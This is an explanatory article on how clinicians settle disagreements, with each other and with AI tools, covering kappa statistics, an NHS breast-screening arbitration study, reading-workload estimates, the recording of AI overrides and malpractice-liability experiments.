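|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reviewer overlooks a drug on the medication list | Show the same reviewer the case again some weeks later | Pointing to the drug |
| Missing information | Only one reviewer has seen last year's scan | Give both reviewers the full record | The missing scan |
| Different thresholds | Both put the chance of cancer at 5%, but only one would recall the woman | Ask for a probability as well as a decision | One threshold for the whole department |
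| Real ambiguity | The evidence is complete and fits two diagnoses equally well | The disagreement survives the other three tests | Follow-up, or the option that does less harm if wrong |

In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same atypia biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Two people are unlikely to agree with each other much more often than each agrees with themselves, so a department should check for slips by having reviewers reread the same cases before it blames anyone's judgement.

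Different thresholds are easy to mistake for different readings of the image. Suppose one radiologist recalls women with more than a 3% chance of cancer and another recalls those above 8%. They will disagree about every woman they both put at 5%, even though they read her mammogram the same way. Asking a third radiologist only adds a third threshold. The department has to choose a single threshold, as it would for treating a suspected lung clot.

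Missing information and real ambiguity also look alike, because in both cases the record does not settle the question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026), which tests AI systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, separates them by allowing four verdicts: yes, no, lack of data and medically ambiguous. One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The verdict is lack of data if nobody tested the patient's blood in that time, and medically ambiguous if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the blood test no longer reflects how the patient's own kidneys are working. In a live case, a clinician can order the missing blood test, but repeating the test would not settle the question for the dialysis patient.

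Two clinicians each gave 25 cases one of four verdicts and agreed on 80% of them. Both worked from the same reports by three AI systems, which had already selected the evidence. Clinicians who had to search the records themselves might agree less often.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A raw agreement rate can mislead because two reviewers guessing at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, in *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed the same 35 cases from a language model adapted to diagnose problems in mothers and children.

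The table below shows whether the clinicians thought the model had been "overthinking", which the instructions defined as going over the possible diagnoses at least three times without new information. It does not show whether they agreed on a diagnosis.

| | Clinician 2: yes | Clinician 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: yes | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Clinician 1: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 35 |

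The calculation has four steps:

1. The clinicians agreed on 7 + 15 = 22 of 35 cases, or 62.9%.
2. Clinician 1 said yes in 15 of 35 cases and clinician 2 in 12 of 35. By chance, both would say yes in (15/35) × (12/35) = 14.7% of cases.
3. By chance, both would say no in (20/35) × (23/35) = 37.6% of cases, so the total agreement expected by chance is 52.2%.
4. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

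> kappa = (0.629 − 0.522) ÷ (1 − 0.522) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the 63% agreement is poor. The kappa estimate is also very uncertain, because with only 35 cases its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.56. A hospital would need about 350 cases to estimate its reviewers' kappa to within about 0.1.

When a finding is rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most cases. The same clinicians also judged whether the model had missed critical information. Clinician 1 said yes three times and clinician 2 once, never about the same case. They agreed on 31 of 35 cases (89%), but kappa was −0.045, slightly worse than chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and two people who say yes this rarely would agree on about 89% of cases by chance. Most AI errors and most serious diseases are rare, so reviewers of clinical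 AI will often meet this problem.

A simple addition is to calculate agreement on yes answers alone, by doubling the number of cases where both clinicians said yes and dividing by the total number of yes answers they gave. For overthinking, this is 14 ÷ 27, or 52%. For missed critical information it is zero, so a manager can see that the two clinicians never both said yes on the same case.

Kappa also cannot show why reviewers disagree. Clinician 1 seems to have been stricter overall. Clinician 1's scores averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of clinical acceptability, compared with 4.09 for clinician 2, and only clinician 1 gave a score as low as 2. Clinician 1 also judged that the model had thought too little 13 times, while clinician 2 did so three times. These gaps suggest that the clinicians applied different thresholds, and discussing the rating scale might narrow the difference. A hospital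 should therefore report all four counts in the table along with kappa.

The figures come from an unusual sample. Adewuyi and colleagues chose many of the cases because the model had failed on them, and both clinicians could see an automatic grader's verdict. Kappa also depends on how common the finding is, so a kappa from one clinic is not a suitable target for another.

### What the HealthBench analysis found

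Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement on a much larger scale, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing language models. Physicians judged whether an AI's response met a specific criterion, such as asking for more context. The analysis covered 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so a typical disagreement was one against one.

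Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what explained the variation in the judgements themselves:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Strict and lenient graders therefore account for little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A hospital that responds to disagreement by looking for a bad reviewer will probably be disappointed, although clinician 1 in the MamaReason review shows that one strict reviewer can matter a lot when there are only two reviewers.

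Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8% of the variation as case-specific noise, including the same physician judging differently on different days. That overstates the noise somewhat. Their statistical model had no separate term for each case, so the 81.8% also includes differences in response quality that the physicians agreed on. Physicians judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time, and they disagreed with each other 22.5% of the time. Those rates give a kappa of about 0.36, which implies that roughly a quarter of the 81.8% reflects agreement about which responses were better. The rest is still by far the largest source of variation.

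They then looked for features that predicted disagreement. A separate group of physicians had already labelled some of the conversations according to what made them uncertain.

| Type of case | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real ambiguity made no difference. One explanation is that physicians can agree that a question has no clear answer, and can agree on whether the AI said so. When context is missing, each physician has to guess the rest of the patient's situation, and their guesses may differ.

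This is useful to anyone who runs a review, because a hospital can often fill in missing information. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the text of the conversation explained little more. Physicians agreed more on clearly good or clearly bad responses than on borderline ones, but that is partly true by definition, since the analysis used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement.

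The physicians graded an AI's text, which is a different task from diagnosing a patient. None of them graded the same case twice, so the analysis cannot separate slips from lasting differences of opinion. Until someone tests this, a hospital should expect to explain only some of the disagreements among its reviewers, and it needs a rule for the rest.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

No trial seems to have compared the main methods on the same cases. For each method, the table shows the resources it requires and what a manager who sees only the final answer would miss.

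| Method | Cost | Speed | What the final answer hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three reviews of every case | Fast if reviewers work in parallel | That somebody dissented, and whether the dissenter was right |
| Senior decision | A few minutes of a scarce person's time | Usually the fastest | The senior's own errors, and any deference to rank |
| Discussion to consensus | Everyone's time at once | Slow if the group meets weekly | Who changed their mind, and whether evidence or status persuaded them |
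| Independent third reader | One more review of each disputed case | Hours or days | Why the first two disagreed |
| Structured adjudication | Writing the criteria, then a longer review | Slow at first, faster once the criteria exist | Patients whom the criteria do not fit |

On a yes-or-no question, having three reviewers vote on every case gives the same answers as sending only disputed cases to an independent third reader, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 cases and 100 disputes, voting on every case takes 3,000 reviews, while using a third reader only for disputes takes 2,100. The extra 900 reviews do reveal cases where a third person would have objected to an agreed answer, so they are worth doing for a sample of the agreed cases.

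CliniCARE-Bench shows that a majority vote can hide errors, although its voters were three AI systems, not people. They were unanimous on 556 of the 750 cases, split two to one on 183 and gave three different verdicts on 11. Chatrath and colleagues had a clinician check 70 of the cases in which at least two systems agreed. The clinician agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 two-to-one verdicts, and sided with the dissenting AI in the other six. If the same proportion held across all 183 two-to-one votes, the majority was wrong on about 46 of them. The researchers sent only the 11 three-way splits to clinicians for a decision, so most of those errors would have stayed in the answer key.

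Letting the senior clinician decide is quick and makes it clear who is responsible. But if the senior clinician is one of the two who disagreed and doesn't look again, the final answer is always the senior's first answer, and the other review takes time without changing the outcome. The rule works better when the senior has not yet seen the case. It also assumes that the senior person knows more about the particular patient, but in Adam Hart's case the charge nurse knew less.

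Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston audited two years of consensus meetings at a breast screening unit in Northern Ireland (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). Readers had disagreed about 815 women. The consensus group recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers, so it discussed about 20 women for each cancer. Robinson and Johnston write that the unit monitored cancers that appeared between screenings, but their abstract does not include the number among the other 503 women.

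Staff at a breast unit in Bath met weekly to discuss every patient whom any reader wanted to recall. Over 18 months, they discussed 395 patients, out of 2,673 mammograms, and decided that 183 needed no further assessment, according to an audit in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*. Those women avoided an unnecessary appointment, but everyone on the list had to wait up to a week.

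An independent third reader tends to find most of the disputed cancers but is less good at clearing healthy women. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of only 52.5% on the mammograms sent to them. Their specificity was much lower than the 98% that ordinary readers achieve across all mammograms because arbitrators saw the difficult cases, so a hospital should not judge its arbitrators against its ordinary readers.

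Structured adjudication means reviewers agree in advance on the criteria, the evidence they need and the possible verdicts. It works best when a disagreement comes from an unstated choice. Suppose reviewers must decide whether a patient had a kidney injury after a CT scan. The patient's creatinine, a waste product that kidneys clear from the blood, was 0.9 mg/dL six months ago, 1.2 on admission and 1.3 after the scan. A rise of 0.3 counts as an injury. A reviewer who compares the last result with the one from six months ago sees a rise of 0.4 and says yes, while one who compares it with the admission result sees a rise of 0.1 and says no. CliniCARE-Bench settles this by requiring reviewers to use the lowest result from 3 to 12 months before admission, if there is one.

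Preparing the criteria takes work. Two clinicians checked each of the benchmark's 25 question types and marked whether each rule came from a guideline, established knowledge or the researchers' own choice. Labeling the researchers' choices is worth copying because it shows reviewers which rules they may reasonably challenge. Written criteria do not prevent mistakes, though. Misapplied criteria were the most common errors clinicians found in the AI systems' reports, ahead of missed evidence.

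For most hospitals, an independent third reader is a sensible default for disputes about a finding, provided that person gives an opinion before seeing the other two opinions. Discussion suits disputes in which the reviewers may have different information. Structured adjudication is worth the effort for questions that come up every week. With any of these methods, reviewers who cannot tell whether the answer is yes or no should say so, then agree on what to watch for and when to look again.

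### The NHS arbitration study

When AI does one of the two readings in double reading, the people who settle disagreements have to judge between a colleague's reading and the AI's. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested this on a large scale in England's National Health Service (NHS) in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). Google made the AI and employed some of the researchers.

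The researchers used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They excluded 4,354 women whose mammograms the AI could not process, mostly because of implants or an unusual number of images, and another 44 with incomplete information, which left 45,602. In the human arm, they used the decisions that two readers had made at the time. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's.

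Centre 1 sent a case to arbitration only if the two readers disagreed, while Centre 2 sent every case that either reader wanted to recall, even if both readers agreed on recall. These rules produced 8,732 arbitrations, and 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, decided them all afresh.

Each pair looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones, then at the first two opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks on the image, but not how confident the AI was. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers trained with a 10-minute video, 100 practice cases with answers and a short pilot.

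The reference standard was unusually thorough, counting a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram. Of the 723 cancers, the original screening found 352, another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 235. The table counts a woman as recalled "before arbitration" if at least one reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
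|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Overall sensitivity is low because it includes cancers that may have been barely visible at the time. After arbitration, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm on either measure, within a preset margin of 5 percentage points. Its sensitivity was 1.2 points higher, which could be due to chance.

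The arbitration panels removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers and the human arm flagged 21. After arbitration, 12 and 8 were still flagged. For next-round cancers, the number flagged fell from 80 to 19 in the AI arm and from 30 to 13 in the human arm.

The human arm also shows how much one panel can differ from another. The original screening found 352 cancers, so the original panels had recalled every one of those women whose case went to arbitration. When new panels reviewed the same mammograms with the same two opinions, they did not recall 26 of the 352 women, but they did recall 21 women whose cancers the original process had missed. The new panels knew that their decisions would not affect patients, which may have made them less careful, but some of the difference is probably the ordinary variation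 that leads a pathologist to disagree with an earlier diagnosis.

### Why the panels overruled the AI

Among the cases that went to arbitration, the AI flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall. The panels correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, or 74%. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. Of those cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round.

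The panels overruled 2,400 AI recalls, and 93 of those women (3.9%) had cancer, compared with 20% of the women whom the AI arm did recall. Unless the panels could tell which of the 2,400 had cancer, catching the 93 would have meant also recalling 2,307 healthy women, which would have more than doubled the number of recalls. The 93 missed cancers are therefore weak grounds for blaming the panels or telling them to trust the AI more.

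Some of the AI's correct recalls were also correct by luck. Experts had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In 36 cases, the AI pointed to healthy tissue in a woman who had a cancer somewhere else. A panel that looked at the marked spot and saw nothing wrong was reading the image properly. The other 48 are harder to excuse, and Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for them:

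- **The cancers were hard to see.** Human readers had not acted on 80 of the 93 at the time.
- **The AI made too many marks.** The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer in general. Extra marks draw the eye away from the right one.
- **The AI didn't compare mammograms over time.** Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, against about half of all those who went to arbitration in the AI arm. If a shadow had not changed in three years, the panel had a good reason to dismiss it, and it knew that the AI had never seen the older image.
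- **The AI gave no explanation.** It drew a box but did not say what kind of abnormality it had found or how sure it was.
- **Most disputes were false alarms.** There was no cancer in 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases, so the panels were looking for something rare.

These are plausible reasons, but the study did not test them. The readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases and in 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with it. This dissatisfaction is not necessarily a sign of distrust, because somebody who has just overruled an AI will naturally say its assessment was poor. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI. Twelve thought it was unreliable because it gave too much weight to calcifications (specks of calcium that are often harmless), and twelve mentioned cases with earlier images.

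The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD also suggests that panels are harder on an AI's flags than on a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that when only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, the panel recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those had cancer. That is about 5 cancers found per 1,000 discussions of a lone radiologist's flag and about 10 per 1,000 discussions of a lone AI flag. The panels may have set a higher bar for the AI, or they may have been good at picking out its few convincing flags. The cancers that later appear among the women they did not recall will help show which.

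*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a German study that added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. The number of cases sent to a consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of cancers found rose from 105 to 115. That is about 86 extra three-person discussions for each extra cancer. All nine of the extra invasive cancers were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The study counted a woman as free of cancer if the meeting decided against further tests, so it could not have detected mistakes like the 93 in London, which Warren and colleagues found only because they waited 39 months.

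### How much time the AI saved

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of readings humans do before arbitration, but the AI disagrees with the first reader more often than a second human does. At centre 1, the share of cases that went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. It rose less at centre 2, from 11.3% to 13.8%, because that centre already sent every proposed recall to a panel.

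Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. They report that total reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Their published counts give a smaller saving:

| Work, in single readings | Centre 1, two humans | Centre 1, human and AI | Centre 2, two humans | Centre 2, human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
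| Number of arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Arbitrations × 5 | 4,455 | 10,790 | 12,790 | 15,625 |
| Total work | 50,493 | 33,809 | 57,956 | 38,208 |

The number of readings falls by 16,684 at centre 1 (33.0% of the original total) and by 19,748 at centre 2 (34.1%).

The paper's Methods section gives no formula, so the reason for the difference has to be inferred from the numbers. Dividing the same savings by the first and second readings alone (totals of 46,038 and 45,166) gives 36.2% and 43.7%, which match the published figures. Warren and colleagues therefore seem to have counted the extra arbitration against the savings from AI but left the existing arbitration out of the original workload. The omission matters most at centre 2, where existing arbitration took more than a fifth of the readers' time.

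An earlier simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, estimated that arbitration would rise from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases and that the workload would fall by between 30.0% and 44.8%. It appears to have counted arbitration in the workload both with and without AI. Calculated that way, the reduction is 30.0% if an arbitration takes four times as long as a single reading and 44.8% if it takes the same time.

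*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, describes the result as a 36–44% reduction in readers' overall time. A programme that planned its staffing around 44% would be short-staffed. Two people still have to read the mammograms of each woman whose images the AI could not process. Adding those 8,708 readings to both arms lowers the combined saving to about 31%, before counting any arbitration those women need.

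The assumption that arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading is a rough, round number. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norway's national screening programme, measured an average of 41 seconds for a single reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a consensus discussion. The discussion therefore takes 3.2 times as much radiologist time if the figure covers one person's time, or 6.4 times as much if two radiologists each spend that long.

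| An arbitration takes | Saving at centre 1 | Saving at centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 single readings | 39% | 39% |
| 5 single readings | 33% | 34% |
| 6.4 single readings | 29% | 31% |
| 10 single readings | 19% | 24% |

The saving is substantial under any of these assumptions. At 41 seconds a reading, and counting an arbitration as five readings, it is about 415 hours of reader time across the 45,602 women. However, the extra arbitration may fall to different people from those whose time is saved. The AI reduces the work of second readers, while centre 1 would need arbitration pairs for 2,158 cases instead of 891. A centre where only a few senior radiologists arbitrate could have idle second readers and a long queue for the panel.

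Real use could also change the disagreement rate. The study used decisions that first readers made knowing a human colleague would read the same mammogram, and they may read differently when the second reader is an AI. Readers do seem to adjust to how their decisions will be checked. Before arbitration, specificity in the human arm was 93.6% at centre 1 and 88.8% at centre 2, where readers knew that a panel would check every recall. After arbitration, specificity was nearly identical at the two centres. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate how much arbitration an AI creates.

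A screening programme can partly control how many cases go to arbitration by choosing the score at which the AI recommends a recall. A higher threshold would mean fewer arbitrations but also fewer early cancers for the panel to consider. Another option, which Warren and colleagues suggest, is to recall patients without a panel when the AI is very confident. That would keep the panel from overruling the AI on some cancers, but it would also remove the check that stopped 2,307 unnecessary recalls, so a programme should first work out from past cases how often the AI is wrong when it is very confident.

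Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may interpret the AI's predictions better if they get feedback on which patients turned out to have cancer. A programme could give panels this feedback by listing every AI recall they overrule and checking the list against later diagnoses. Most of the women on the list will turn out to be healthy, but the few who have cancer would show the panel which of the AI's marks it should have examined more closely.

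## Recording overrides and deciding who is responsible

After a disagreement is settled, someone still has to answer for the decision if it harms the patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means reassuring the patient and documenting why there will be no biopsy. If the AI was right, the override delays treatment, and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

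The endocrinologist faces more risk of blame for overriding the AI than for accepting its flags. Suppose the AI flags 100 nodules that the endocrinologist considers benign, and five are cancers. Overriding every flag spares 95 patients a needless biopsy but delays five diagnoses, and any of those five patients might sue. Accepting every flag puts the 95 through a biopsy, but each benign result looks like prudent medicine. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore accept flags they believe are wrong.

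### Whether review shifts responsibility to doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for an AI system's safety from its developer to the clinician. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. When they must also approve the output of software whose reasoning they cannot see, a patient harmed by a faulty tool can blame them.

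The argument is most convincing where nobody else has checked the tool. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but emergency departments often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores, and primary care often uses general-purpose language models. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals used without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An outside validation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a failure that nurses could not have noticed by responding to its alerts.

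The main reply is that a patient needs an identifiable professional who answers for the decision. The thyroid patient can ask the endocrinologist to explain it, complain to a licensing board or go to court, but can do none of this with the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, a study of focus groups from several disciplines, concludes that clinical judgement is not always reliable but that the clinician is accountable for it, whereas AI is not accountable for its outputs. Patients also seem to want a professional to be responsible. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary.

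The reply gives a good reason for a clinician to make and explain the decision, but not for the clinician to answer for defects in the tool. As the gastroenterology article points out, an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data, change a software update or detect on their own that the system's performance has drifted. The legal scholar Nicholson Price makes a similar distinction. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewing clinicians clear and limited roles, so that oversight does not set them up for failure, and to support them with training and monitoring.

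Making reviewers accountable for every error also takes up their time, as it did for the physicians who verified every chronic-disease report in full. A hospital can reduce that burden by stating which errors it expects the reviewer to catch. For the thyroid tool, it might expect the endocrinologist to compare the flag with the image and the patient's history, and assign someone else to track whether the tool's flags are usually right.

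### What an override record should contain

An override record should let a later reader see what the clinician thought, what the AI produced and why the clinician decided as they did. In the thyroid case, it might look like this:

| Entry | Thyroid example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Clinician's initial view | Benign cyst, no biopsy, entered before the AI's result appeared |
| AI output | Highly suspicious, with the software version and the images it analysed |
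| Final decision | No biopsy, repeat ultrasound in six months |
| Reason | The nodule is filled with fluid in every view, and the flag seems to come from a bright artefact at its edge |

A clinician's initial view shows whether the AI changed anything only if the clinician enters it before seeing the AI's answer. The hospital should also record the outcome later, such as the result of a repeat scan.

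Many systems record much less. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes health insurers whose reviewers approve AI recommendations in batches while the software stores a name and a timestamp. The article comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem, CureIS Healthcare, but its main point also applies to hospitals. Patient records change, so a hospital that looks up a case a year later may see a blood test that nobody had at the time. Hospitals therefore need to keep a copy of the information available to the AI and the clinician at the time of the decision.

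It also needs to keep that copy long enough to learn whether the override was right. According to Cognizant, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. In the London breast screening study, doctors diagnosed some of the cancers up to 39 months after the mammogram. A screening programme that deleted its records after six months could not check its overrides against these later diagnoses.

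Doctors' organisations have begun to offer guidance. *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) describes a framework from Medical Protection, which supports doctors who face claims and complaints. One of the framework's two parts, RECORDS, covers documenting AI-assisted decisions.

The records can help improve the system as well as defend a clinician. If reviewers keep reversing the same kind of recommendation, the fault probably lies in the rule, the data or the model, and Knight suggests treating repeated overrides as a signal to change it. *Resolution 5 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the American Medical Association in April, asks hospitals to hold regular physician-led meetings on the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. In the earlier example with 1,080 flags a month, spending two minutes on each case would take 36 hours of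 meetings. A hospital could instead discuss all overrides that ended badly, plus a random sample of other overrides and of accepted outputs.

### How mandatory reasons can push clinicians to accept

If only overrides need a written reason, accepting the AI's output is the quickest way to finish. In the sepsis example at the start, the nurse overrode 84 of 135 flags. At two minutes each, writing the reasons would take 2.8 hours. The nurse may start to accept some doubtful flags to avoid this work, and the resulting fall in the override rate would look like growing trust in the software.

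Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the AI can be useful when the AI is usually right, as Penda's red alerts were, because it might make them think twice before dismissing good advice. The same rule would do harm with a sepsis tool whose flags are mostly false. Before requiring a reason, a hospital should check whether the clinician or the AI is more often right when they disagree.

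The hospital could remove the imbalance by asking for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, but only in some cases. If the software asked the nurse to explain a random fifth of all 135 decisions, the nurse would write 27 short notes, which would take 54 minutes. For decisions where an error could be serious, the hospital could require a reason every time.

The reasons clinicians record for overrides may be unreliable. A clinician who has to fill in a box before moving on may choose the first item on the menu or type a few meaningless letters. A clinician who expects a court to read the note may write a defensive reason instead of the real one.

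A hospital can test how reliable its recorded override reasons are. It can shuffle the menu of reasons for a month and see whether the most common choice changes, which would mean that clinicians were choosing by position. It can also have a second clinician read a sample of charts without seeing the recorded reasons and write down the most likely reason for each override. If many of these differ from the recorded reasons, the hospital should not use its records to improve the AI or judge staff.

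### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Some doctors worry about the legal consequences of overruling an AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one doctor asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Interviewees disagreed about whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation.

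Few real cases exist, so researchers have given invented ones to members of the public. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

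Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor either followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the dose she received harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
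|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.

All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, and that it leaves them free to accept or reject unusual recommendations.

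The US ratings suggest, however, that overriding the AI still counts against a doctor. Among doctors who gave the same dose, those whose dose matched the AI's recommendation scored 0.42 points higher, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points, whatever the AI had recommended. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation and gives standard care therefore scores slightly lower than one who accepts it.

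The study's test of similarity was also lenient. It counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, although the penalty for rejecting standard advice was only 0.71 points among US adults. The confidence interval is more informative. It suggests that accepting nonstandard advice changed the US rating by between −0.14 and 0.41 points.

These effects are modest. Every average in the table is above the scale's midpoint, so participants leaned towards finding even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. They judged a single written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

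Experiments in radiology found a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality. Telling them the AI's error rates softened this judgement, which makes sense because ignoring a flag looks less careless if most of the tool's flags are false. A hospital that knows its tool's positive predictive value should therefore keep that figure with the override records.

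A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work makes a difference. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result.

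According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7% of participants sided against the radiologist who read once and 52.9% against the one who read twice. The researchers assigned the 282 participants to only two versions. If the two groups were of similar size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 11 to 33 percentage points. Without any AI, 56.3% sided against the radiologist, but that figure seems to come from a separate group.

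Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, though the percentages imply about 41%. AuntMinnie's account suggests that jurors punished doctors for accepting the AI's output without scrutiny, but the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions of the case.

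The second reading protected the radiologist but did not help the patient, who suffered the same brain damage either way. A hospital might adopt two readings to lower its legal risk and wrongly assume that care had become safer. The finding still gives clinicians a reason to record an initial view, because the entry is evidence that they looked before the AI influenced them.

### What current rules require

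Rules on human review differ in whom they cover and what they require of the reviewer. Most require a qualified person with some authority, but few address that person's workload.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign that oversight to competent people. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that these people must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate the system, and that oversight should counter automation bias. Article 26 also calls for the "necessary support". A hospital could reasonably read this as including enough time, but the article sets no minimum amount.

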